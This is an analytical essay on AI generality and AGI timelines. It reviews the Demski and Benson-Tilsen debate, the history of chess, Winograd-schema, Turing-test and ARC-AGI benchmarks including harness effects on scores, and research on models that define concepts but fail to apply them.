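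The missing update also weakens Demski's version of the argument that small steps lead to generality, because fluent writing may show only that scaling works on tasks that need little general intelligence. He needs examples of small steps that made the models better at handling unfamiliar problems.

### Is creativity whatever AI can't do yet?

Demski worries that "creativity" serves as a "god of the gaps" in arguments about AI. The term comes from theology, where it describes a God whom believers invoke to explain whatever science can't, and whose role shrinks as science advances. People could draw the line between human and machine thinking in many places, and someone who draws it around what machines haven't done yet may mistake a temporary difference for a fundamental one.

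Benson-Tilsen says you have an idea in an "originary" way if it arises in you rather than being copied, even if someone else had it first. He thinks a child mostly works out for herself what a chair is and then learns that people call it a "chair", whereas a language model gets the concept from people.

Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about an experiment in which a model that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Demski took this as a sign of a little creativity. Benson-Tilsen said the model had only attached a label to ideas it already had, which he called the unimportant part. That sounded to Demski like god-of-the-gaps reasoning. Benson-Tilsen thought Demski had misread the paper, and they never resolved the disagreement.

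Demski admits that a careless definition of creativity can also be too broad. If human knowledge means only what people have written down, a calculator is creative whenever it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

The obvious defence against the charge is to state in advance what AI will not do soon and not change it later, and Benson-Tilsen has largely done so. In 2025 he repeated his three predictions from 2023, though he added that instead of 300 times less training data, he perhaps should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. That change would make the prediction harder to refute, so Demski has some grounds for suspicion. But Benson-Tilsen has also revised his view in a way that hurts his case, by allowing that AI may soon form some new concepts of its own in an impoverished way.

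Benson-Tilsen doesn't treat every current AI failure as fundamental. Cole Wyeth, a commenter who also doubts short timelines, pointed to the models' poor performance at running a vending machine business and playing Pokémon. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wouldn't be very surprised if AI soon took over some jobs of that kind, or if self-driving cars soon worked. Someone who just pointed to whatever AI can't yet do would have accepted Wyeth's examples.

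Even a criterion set in advance can be hard to apply. Benson-Tilsen suggested removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training data, and said he would be impressed if the model could then answer questions about the subject after some examples and time to think. When someone pressed him on the details, he called the example underspecified. He couldn't say, for instance, whether the data should still include the cross product, a mathematical operation that physicists now use to define angular momentum but that was developed much later.

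Mathematicians have run into the same problem with real results. *Mo Putera's Shortform* describes the reception of a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro, another OpenAI model. Jared Lichtman, an expert on the problem, said the proof was from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary volume in which God keeps the most beautiful proofs. The discussion also includes a defence of calling mathematics original only if it involves new concepts, since mathematicians invent definitions as well as prove theorems. That standard matches Benson-Tilsen's prediction from 2023, so it wasn't invented to deny this model credit. Even a beautiful proof might not meet it, and many people will see that as exactly what Demski was worried about.

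### Research that needs little creativity

In his fourth reply, Demski accepts most of what Benson-Tilsen says about creativity. AI companies concentrate on programming because it helps them automate their own research. If AI did all the hard but routine work, engineers could spend more of their time thinking creatively, and the next big change in training methods would come sooner.

Demski thinks a shortage of labor has held back AI research for decades. A professor might have a vision that takes several generations of graduate students thirty years to implement, and he asks what happens if that takes a few weeks instead. Even if models only become a better "sponge" for human knowledge, they could find every good idea in the existing papers and combine them in one system, with people still directing the work.

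Benson-Tilsen reports that people give him a version of this reply. They argue that the "convex hull" of existing concepts, roughly everything you can reach by blending them, is enough to start rapid self-improvement. He agrees that AI can speed up research but doubts that it will more than double the speed of the research that matters. He thinks AGI requires the kind of ideas that most people never have and even a genius has only a few of. He also thinks that ten times as much free time wouldn't produce them ten times as fast, and that the companies aren't working on them anyway.

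Of the replies, this one most clearly separates the missing update from the forecast. A person could conclude that programming takes little general intelligence and therefore expect AGI sooner, because AI research would be easier to automate. But the reply may still depend on current models having a little creativity. Near the end, Demski concedes that a wave of AI-enabled innovation may not come if they have none, depending on what "creativity" means.

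Some recent evidence supports him on the routine work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), the writer raises the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. The writer expects especially strong progress on large programming tasks that are easy to check and need little novel thinking. Benson-Tilsen could accept all of that progress without changing his mind about the ideas.

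If combining existing knowledge were enough to transform research, we would also expect discoveries to be speeding up. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, collected public data on this in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws in software, some in mathematics, and no dramatic one in optimisation. The last result counts slightly against Demski's view, since it is usually easy to check whether one solution to an optimisation problem is better than another. But METR describes its observations as very loose, and AI companies may be keeping discoveries to themselves.

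### How far the numbers moved

Late in the dialogue, Demski tried to walk through the next few years. Major changes in training had come about once every two years, so he expected only one or two more before AI assistants began to speed up research significantly. For AI to take off before 2030, either those changes would have to produce research assistants capable of major innovation, or scaling alone would have to do so before the money ran out around 2028. He wasn't sure this was plausible, and lowered his probability to about 30%.

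Demski's drop to 30% is weak evidence that Benson-Tilsen's arguments are better, because Demski had warned at the start that his timelines depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. He tended to expect superintelligence in decades after talking with Benson-Tilsen, and in less than ten years after talking with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

Benson-Tilsen didn't change his estimate. In the comments he put his own probability for 2030 at around 1% or 0.5%, so Demski's final figure is still 30 to 60 times as high. He said he would disagree with someone who gave 10%, but might find little to discuss on that basis alone. If someone gave around 25%, he would expect to be able to find the source of the disagreement.

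People can doubt that language models will become AGI without giving estimates as low as his. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis wrote that he was surer than ever that language models won't scale to AGI. He still put about a 20% probability on a group of scenarios in which they become a transformative technology or even kill everyone.

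### Breadth as evidence of generality

Some people think the argument about when AGI will arrive is already out of date because current language models are generally intelligent. Demski is close to this view. He says that on a line from narrow to general, language models would be extremely far from every other AI system ever built, such as chess engines and programs that look for specific things in X-rays. He proposed calling current systems AGI and reserving "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for the dangerous ones. Benson-Tilsen refused because half their argument was about whether current systems are generally intelligent at all.

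The case for the view rests partly on fairness. We judge whether a person has general intelligence by talking to her and seeing how she copes with different problems, not by looking inside her head. If she does well at enough of them, we conclude that she has it. Language models can discuss more subjects than any person. If we also ask them to come up with important new concepts, we are asking for something that very few people ever do.

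A commenter on the dialogue made a similar point about scientists. Society might have to raise a billion people to get one who noticeably advances a particular field, yet nobody concludes that the others lack general intelligence. The commenter also gave little weight to GPT-4's mistakes in elementary arithmetic, since everybody makes such mistakes.

Benson-Tilsen answered that nearly every child has the ability he means, because children build their whole picture of the world largely for themselves. The only reason they don't advance human knowledge is that others got there first. Demski thought the arithmetic mistakes did matter. It seemed to him that a language model working without tools does well up to about eight digits and then fails abruptly, whereas a person's errors increase slowly as the numbers get longer. He hadn't tested this thoroughly, and he thought the difference might disappear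 in larger models.

How strongly broad success supports general intelligence depends on what else could explain it. When a person does well in many subjects, general intelligence is the only plausible common explanation, because nobody lives long enough to read the answers to everything. For a language model, the training data are another possible explanation, and we can't tell from breadth alone which is right, as in the example with five tests. So we can reasonably ask for more evidence from a language model than from a person, just as we'd ask for more from a student who might have seen the exam paper.

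However, the explanation from data becomes weaker the more it has to cover. It works well for textbook questions, but to explain an answer that nobody had written down, we have to say that the model combined information from the data. Demski calls everything that follows from existing knowledge the "deductive closure" of that knowledge. A system that could reach all of it would solve many problems unlike those in its training, and it would be unreasonable to call that mere coverage of the data.

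Benson-Tilsen states his position in a way that allows for impressive results. He says that a performance by current AI can have at most two of three qualities: it can be interesting (new and useful), superhuman, or general, meaning that it reflects understanding the system can apply in other fields. OpenAI's counterexample seems to be both interesting and superhuman. Refuting him would require showing that the model can also apply the understanding behind the result in other fields. Neither the result itself nor a long list of successes in other subjects would show that.

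### The argument from evolution

Another objection, from one of Benson-Tilsen's readers, is that human evolution sets an upper limit on how hard it is to build general intelligence. Evolution is a slow, unthinking process, yet it produced a general intelligence in a brain that runs on about 10 watts. Engineers can plan ahead and are free of many of biology's constraints. Language models show that methods using far fewer resources than evolution achieve at least something, so the true difficulty is probably well below the limit. The reader added that a problem evolution solved can contain only a limited number of independent, very difficult obstacles, and that language models have overcome some of them, though perhaps the easier ones.

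Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this. He expects people to be able to build AGI about a million times faster than evolution did. Animals have had nervous systems for more than 500 million years, and a millionth of that is 500 years. His figure is loose, but it shows that we can infer little about the next decade from the limit.

He disagrees that evolution succeeded by brute force. Many kinds of changes arose over a very long time, and natural selection filtered them by how whole organisms fared over their lives. An engineer who wants to copy this process with fewer resources has to omit parts of the search, possibly including those that produced general intelligence.

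A commenter on the dialogue offered a stronger version, in which nearly all the machinery of the human mind was in place by the time of the chimpanzees, if not the macaques, and the rest was scaling. But even if that is right, evolution first took hundreds of millions of years to build the machinery. The success of scaling in human evolution is encouraging for AI only if current systems already contain something equivalent to that machinery.

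The original argument treats the obstacles as independent, and this matters. If general intelligence required overcoming twenty separate obstacles of similar difficulty, and language models had overcome eight in a few years, we could expect them to overcome the rest fairly soon. But if most of what remains depends on one ability that language models lack, we can infer little from the first eight about how long that ability will take to develop. The missing update also affects the count, because some apparent obstacles, such as writing a good essay, may never have been obstacles to general intelligence.

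The reader also pointed out that evolution produced intelligence without philosophy, so people might reach AGI by tinkering, without first understanding what intelligence is. Benson-Tilsen agrees that people will probably reach AGI within decades or centuries, but thinks this will require more original thought about intelligence. If scaling stalls, he expects some of the researchers now working on it to turn to such thinking, which is one reason he considers AGI more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027.

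## Tests once thought to need general intelligence, from chess to ARC-AGI

Chess is the best-known task that people thought needed general intelligence until a machine did it without any. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. Even so, Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

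The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated more boldly in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought programs that could do so would have general intelligence, and that one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

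He changed his mind in February 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought," he told The Spokesman-Review. "Now, I realize it doesn't." Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch in May 1997.

Hofstadter could draw this conclusion from a single game because Deep Blue's method was known. A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line with a formula that includes factors such as the remaining pieces and the king's safety. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move, to find the move with the best guaranteed result.

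Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in its average three minutes per move, according to the Washington Examiner. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so 36 billion positions would cover not quite seven moves ahead, counting White's and Black's moves separately. Programs can look up to twice as far by skipping lines that can't affect the choice. If Black has a reply that wins White's queen for nothing, the program can reject White's move without examining Black's other replies.

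This method would not help with poetry. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an observer who learned that the successful system wasn't general lowered her belief that the task required generality from 80% to 7%. Deep Blue closely matches that example, because nobody had to run further tests to find out whether it was general.

But the result depended on enormous computing speed. With unlimited computing power, a program could search every possible game and play perfectly, and the same is true of any task with clear rules and a definite end. How much generality a task requires therefore depends on how much computing power and data a system may use. Hofstadter may have been nearly right about a machine with the speed of a 1979 computer. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that chess programs rely on the limited number of legal moves in each position. The board game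 Go has many more, and programs that mainly searched stayed far below the best players. AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016 by combining search with trained neural networks, but like the chess programs, it could play only one game.

Not everyone had to change their minds about chess. Davis recalls that Hofstadter's guess seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he says hindsight may be deceiving him. Other experts underestimated how well computers could play using search. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admits that after Kasparov's victory in 1996 he told his AI students that computers wouldn't challenge the best players for many years.

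### Common sense and conversation

Davis later helped design a test that was supposed to be much harder to pass by calculation. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Hector Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern collected pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small". The reader has to say what "it" refers to. Changing one word changes the answer, and seeing why seems to require some knowledge of objects and containers. They chose the sentences so that a program couldn't easily find the answer from statistics about which words occur together.

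The best entry in a 2016 competition got 58% right, when guessing would get about half. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le got 64% by replacing the pronoun with each possible answer and using a language model to calculate which sentence was more probable. By the end of 2019, systems were scoring about 90%, after training on tens of thousands of similar problems that researchers had paid people to write.

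It was unclear whether these systems had learned common sense or only how to answer the questions. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested models that had no special training on such problems, and gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. Popular language models did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent progress had come from the special training. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2022 review, Davis, Morgenstern and their coauthors accept that AI systems had beaten the test and discuss what this implies for using one task as a stand-in for intelligence.

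This is good evidence that the task required less than its designers thought, but only for the systems of that time. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got 87.5% on a larger and harder set of such problems after seeing five examples. Special training can't explain that score in the same way. GPT-4 may have had some of the common sense that the 2019 systems lacked, even though the test didn't require it.

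Sarah Constantin reached the missing update's conclusion about writing four years before Benson-Tilsen did. Her essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) discusses GPT-2 texts that OpenAI had picked as good examples. They looked completely normal when she skimmed them, but when she concentrated, she found contradictions, such as four-horned unicorns that scientists had named after their one distinctive horn, and a day that turned to dusk as the morning mist cleared. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot", and that imitating a style well enough to fool an inattentive reader doesn't take human intelligence.

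Constantin suspected that a lot of human language doesn't take much general intelligence either. She cited the economist Robin Hanson, who found that most of his students learned which words go together and gave wrong answers when an exam question required more. She had also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, though the vast majority couldn't solve a simple maths problem. If she is right, fluent speech is weaker evidence of other abilities than we assume, in people as well as in machines. Several readers objected that they could easily tell in conversation how intelligent someone was, and she conceded that her experience might be less universal than she had thought.

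Such a conclusion can quickly go out of date. In the same essay, Constantin thought explicit reasoning was generally beyond the machine learning of 2019, citing the fact that GPT-2's texts stopped making sense when read carefully. Later models write texts that still make sense under careful reading. This is a harder task than the one GPT-2 managed, and GPT-2's success is little evidence of what it requires.

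In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this version with nearly 300 participants and five-minute conversations in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When they told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Without those instructions, interrogators picked it 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, was picked 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o without a role to play.

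The instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score, but they can't have given it any more general intelligence. The test therefore measured, in large part, how human the model sounded in small talk, which many interrogators tried. This supports Constantin's view of casual conversation. But Turing's own sample questions included a chess problem and a request for a sonnet. A test that gave interrogators hours to ask about unfamiliar problems would have different requirements, and these results don't show whether GPT-4.5 would pass it.

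### The AI effect and "AI-complete" problems

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with the best-known version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that AI researchers are left with only the problems they haven't solved.

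Making the missing update can look like arbitrarily shifting standards, because both involve lowering one's opinion of a task after a machine succeeds at it. But the update needs a reason besides the machine's success. For chess, people knew how the machine worked and that it could do nothing else. For the Winograd schemas, the models failed when researchers changed the scoring and removed the special training. How often people shift their standards without such a reason is a separate question.

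AI researchers once listed the tasks they thought required general intelligence. They called these tasks "AI-complete", a term Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science. An efficient way to solve any one NP-complete problem would give us an efficient way to solve them all, because mathematicians have proved that each can be translated into the others. Erik Mueller made the same claim about AI problems in a 1987 dissertation, saying that if we solved one, we could solve them all. The usual examples included understanding language, computer vision, translation and driving. Nobody had such proofs for these tasks, so the lists recorded opinions about what the tasks require.

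Lists of AI-complete tasks rarely specified how well a task had to be done, which can change what it requires. Programs that could only translate were producing useful translations well before chatbots, so translation at that standard wasn't AI-complete, though someone could still argue that translating a difficult poem is.

But the idea behind the lists was partly right. It implied that AI would learn to do these tasks at around the same time, and language models did acquire translation, question answering and much of computer vision within a few years. As in the example with five tests, either general ability or broad training data could explain the timing.

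### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, tried to design a test that would be immune to this problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published in 2019, he argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several details, his formula is:

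intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how much the task differs from what the system practised. If two systems play a new game equally well, but one practised for ten games and the other for ten million, the formula gives the first a much higher score. Deep Blue would score close to zero despite its skill, because its designers supplied its knowledge of chess and it couldn't learn a second game.

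The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is Chollet's attempt to hold knowledge and experience constant. It consists of puzzles with coloured grids, each with its own rule. A solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after the rule has been applied, and then has to produce the result for a new grid, with every cell correct. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Here is a made-up example, with numbers for colours and dots for black:

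```
Example 1                   Example 2                   Test

1 1 . . 2     1 1 . . .     1 1 . . 3     . . . . 3     4 . . . .
1 1 . . 2  →  1 1 . . .     . . . . 3  →  . . . . 3     4 . 6 6 6  →  ?
. . . . 2     . . . . .     . . . . 3     . . . . 3     . . . 6 6
```

In the first example, one shape stays and the other disappears. The rule could be to keep the shape on the left, the one with colour 1, the wider one or the one with more cells. The second example rules out the first three, because the shape that disappears there is on the left, has colour 1 and is wider. In the test grid, the five 6s therefore stay and the two 4s disappear. Most people see this in a few seconds without having practised it.

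The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now maintains the ARC-AGI tests and runs a yearly competition. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved all of them, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, so for years ARC-AGI seemed to be the task that showed what language models lacked.

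### Three ways to solve the grid puzzles

The first moderately successful method was search, much as in chess. The programmer writes a set of small functions, such as "find the shapes", "pick the largest" and "draw it on an empty grid". The computer then tries combinations of them until one turns every example input into the right output. With 150 functions, there are about 3.4 million three-step programs, which a computer can try quickly, but there are 76 billion five-step programs. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles this way. ARC Prize later reported that all of that year's entries together had solved 49%. So even while language models were still failing the test, people had a strong reason to doubt that half of it required general intelligence.

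OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took a very different approach in December 2024, writing out long chains of thought and, for its best result, making a very large number of attempts at each puzzle. An early version scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 wasn't AGI, partly because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

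In 2025, researchers found a third approach that used much smaller neural networks. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million, and GPT-3 had 25,000 times as many. Neither of the two small networks can read or write sentences. The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as grids of numbers, and repeatedly uses each to improve the other.

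CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, starts with an untrained network of about 76,000 parameters for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone to find the shortest description that reproduces all the given grids. In the example above, "keep the shape with more cells" is a shorter description than a list of every cell that changes, and it also fills in the missing answer. ARC Prize gave the Tiny Recursive Model first place and CompressARC third place in its 2025 paper awards.

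| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program search, 2020 winner | none | about 20% | 1.6% |
| o3, early version | undisclosed | 75.7% to 87.5% | not given |
| o3 as released, medium effort | undisclosed | 53% | 3.0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | about 7 million | about 45% | about 8% |
| CompressARC | about 76,000 | about 20% to 34% | about 4% |

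The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But a network that can only solve grid puzzles scored nearly as high as the released version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and higher than it on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor.

These small solvers provide better evidence about the task than o3 does. An observer already knows that the Tiny Recursive Model isn't general, so when it solves a puzzle, she can only lower her estimate of how much general intelligence the puzzle requires. Once she knows that a tiny network can solve it, o3's success on the same puzzle is much weaker evidence that o3 is general. o3 could have solved the puzzle in a similarly narrow way, though the small solver's success doesn't show that it did.

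ARC Prize's analysis of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model supports this reading. When the testers trained the network only on the examples from the puzzles it would have to solve, without the other training puzzles, its score on a public set fell from 41% to 31%. Most of its score therefore didn't depend on applying what it learned from one puzzle to another.

This evidence has two limits. The small networks fail at more than half of the puzzles, and those may require more generality than the ones they solve. Their designers also knew the format of the hidden ARC puzzles, though not the puzzles themselves. They made more examples by rotating the grids and swapping the colours, because they knew that this usually leaves the rule intact. Some of the general intelligence behind the score was therefore theirs. Chollet anticipated this in 2019, when he argued that a proper test should be new to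 the developers as well as to the system.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that are harder to solve by trying many short programs. Several rules may apply at once, or a rule may depend on the context. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training, though the average participant scored about 60%. In May 2025, the best AI systems scored 3.0%.

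By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). The company Poetiq scored 54% at $30 per puzzle with software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly propose, check and improve its answers. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in its own results table.

Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the test. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a kind of overfitting in which a model has learned a lot about similar puzzles without seeing the private ones. When the testers gave a Gemini 3 model grids of plain numbers, its reasoning mentioned the colours that ARC uses for those numbers, although nobody had told it the colours. This doesn't mean that it had memorised any answers, but Chollet's measure divides skill by experience, and nobody outside the companies knows how much experience the models have had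 with such puzzles.

The 2026 competition results are stronger evidence about the task. Entries must run offline with limited computing power. In 2025, the winning entry scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna won with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, published on a small technology news site, that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

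Unlike the Tiny Recursive Model, Chen's entry can't be treated as a system without any generality, because it used openly available AI models. The 76-million-parameter network is a clearer case. A year earlier, tiny networks solved about 8% of ARC-AGI-2, and someone might have concluded that they couldn't solve the rest. Good narrow solvers take time to build, so the current lack of one is only weak evidence that a task requires generality.

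### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition. The launch announcement by ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI systems. A later revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper put the AI score at 0.50%.

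Those low scores were due partly to the models and partly to ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move from a record of past actions and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part of it. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

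OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, and we wouldn't conclude that she lacked general intelligence. The company also estimates that an average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The claim that people score 100% means people can solve every game, not that a typical person plays each one efficiently.

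ARC Prize replied that its standard approach leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. It later decided to publish results for two setups. The "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

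With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than Astra scored with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also notes that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

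A better harness can reveal a model's ability or replace it, depending on what the harness contains. The adapter provides only memory, with no information about the games or strategy for exploring them. The 99.9% is therefore a fairer measure of what Astra can learn than the 62.7%, although the Standard harness remains useful for comparing companies. ARC Prize also tested Astra while letting it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Astra had to invent these tools, but the testers credited the result to the model and its tools together, because the people in the study didn't even have a scratch pad.

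Astra's success is much better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's was. Astra had no software written for the games, and the same model also writes programs and analyses scientific data. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize reports that it had wrongly expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Anyone who says that the games need less general intelligence than assumed has to explain how Astra learned their rules in fewer actions than people did.

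Part of the explanation may be that the ARC-AGI-3 games are a narrow kind of problem. ARC Prize had said at the launch, and again in September, that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Each game has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, unlike in much of real life. A company could also build thousands of similar games for training, using the public ones as a guide, though the results don't show that this happened.

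Purpose-built systems have since done well at the games too. In the summer of 2026, the team Tufa Labs won an interim prize with a small language model that treated each game as a programming problem. The model turned the screen into variables, wrote code, took an action and checked the result (ARC Prize, 2026). In December, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Chen's team finished 1.40 points behind.

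The competition uses its own private games, so we can't compare that score exactly with Astra's. But someone who attributed Astra's whole result to general intelligence in September should have partly revised that judgment in December. If people can get a small model most of the way to a strong result by designing good software around it, the games require less of the model itself than they seemed to. How much to revise is less clear than for the grid puzzles, because a small language model has some generality and its designers supplied more.

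Scores in the latest results still depend on the harness. Faisal reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. The two models with adapter scores are 20.5 points apart on the Standard harness but only 2.5 points apart with adapters.

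### The tasks that nobody has automated

Chess, the Winograd schemas and the grid puzzles are a biased sample because they are all tasks that AI systems have already done. Suppose that people in 1980 had listed 100 tasks that they thought required general intelligence. If they were right about 90 of them, narrow programs would eventually do the other ten. If they were right about only ten, narrow programs would eventually do 90. In both cases, people would have overestimated how much general intelligence every one of the solved tasks needed, so we can't work out from the solved tasks alone how often people were right. We would have to look at the whole list, including the tasks that remain and how hard people have tried to automate them.

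The choice of examples is also biased. Hofstadter's guess is famous because it was wrong, while few people remember that Davis disagreed with it. The usual examples also leave out tasks whose difficulty people underestimated. In 1966, researchers at MIT planned to have students build a large part of a vision system over one summer, but recognising everyday objects in photographs took the field almost half a century. Vision may have needed data and computing power more than generality, but a list of tasks that proved easier than expected would never include it.

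One way to avoid hindsight is to write down what a success would show before anyone achieves it. According to Faisal, ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. That ability is close to what Benson-Tilsen says current systems lack. People who share his view could say now whether solving those tasks would change their minds, and which small solver or follow-up test would persuade them that the tasks required less general intelligence than they seemed to.

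We also can't predict from past cases when the pattern will end. As long as no AI system is general, every task that AI does can be done without general intelligence, so it will always be right to lower our estimate of how much the task needs. A general system would do the remaining tasks as well, but an observer who had learned from chess to explain what AI can do by lowering that estimate would at first see nothing unusual in its successes.

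## Experiments on what a success implies

Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually write one, and someone who can add in base ten can learn to add in base nine. Researchers have tested whether such abilities also go together in AI models. They take a task that a model does well and check whether the model can also do a second task that we would expect of any person who can do the first. If the model lacks the second ability, the first task doesn't require it.

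But a model can fail the follow-up task without lacking the ability. The prompt may be confusing, the scoring software may reject a correct answer because of its format, or the testers may leave the model too little room to reason. Researchers call it failed elicitation when a test doesn't bring out an ability the model has.

This changes the update a lot. In the earlier example with invented numbers, one wrong answer lowered the observer's belief that explaining category theory requires generality from 42% to 15%. If the wording had been so bad that a general system would fail 60% of the time and any other system 90%, her belief would have fallen only to 35%.

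### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why exams work for people. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, but we trust it because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has 8 syllables instead of 7 will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one or two questions will expose it.

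The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible definition or example into valid and invalid ones. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can get right only if her interpretation is entirely correct. A model might answer the keystone correctly but get other cases wrong, because it has an interpretation that no person would have. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the villages that consisted only of façades.

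A human exam is therefore a valid test for models if they misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. It would also be valid if a model made inhuman mistakes but the exam happened to catch them. However, people write exams with only human mistakes in mind.

To measure how often models can define a concept but fail to apply it, researchers asked seven models released in 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fit the concept, to produce an example under given constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed,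 it correctly answered that it didn't.

In a separate test, each model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, and the testers later asked it whether its own text was an example.

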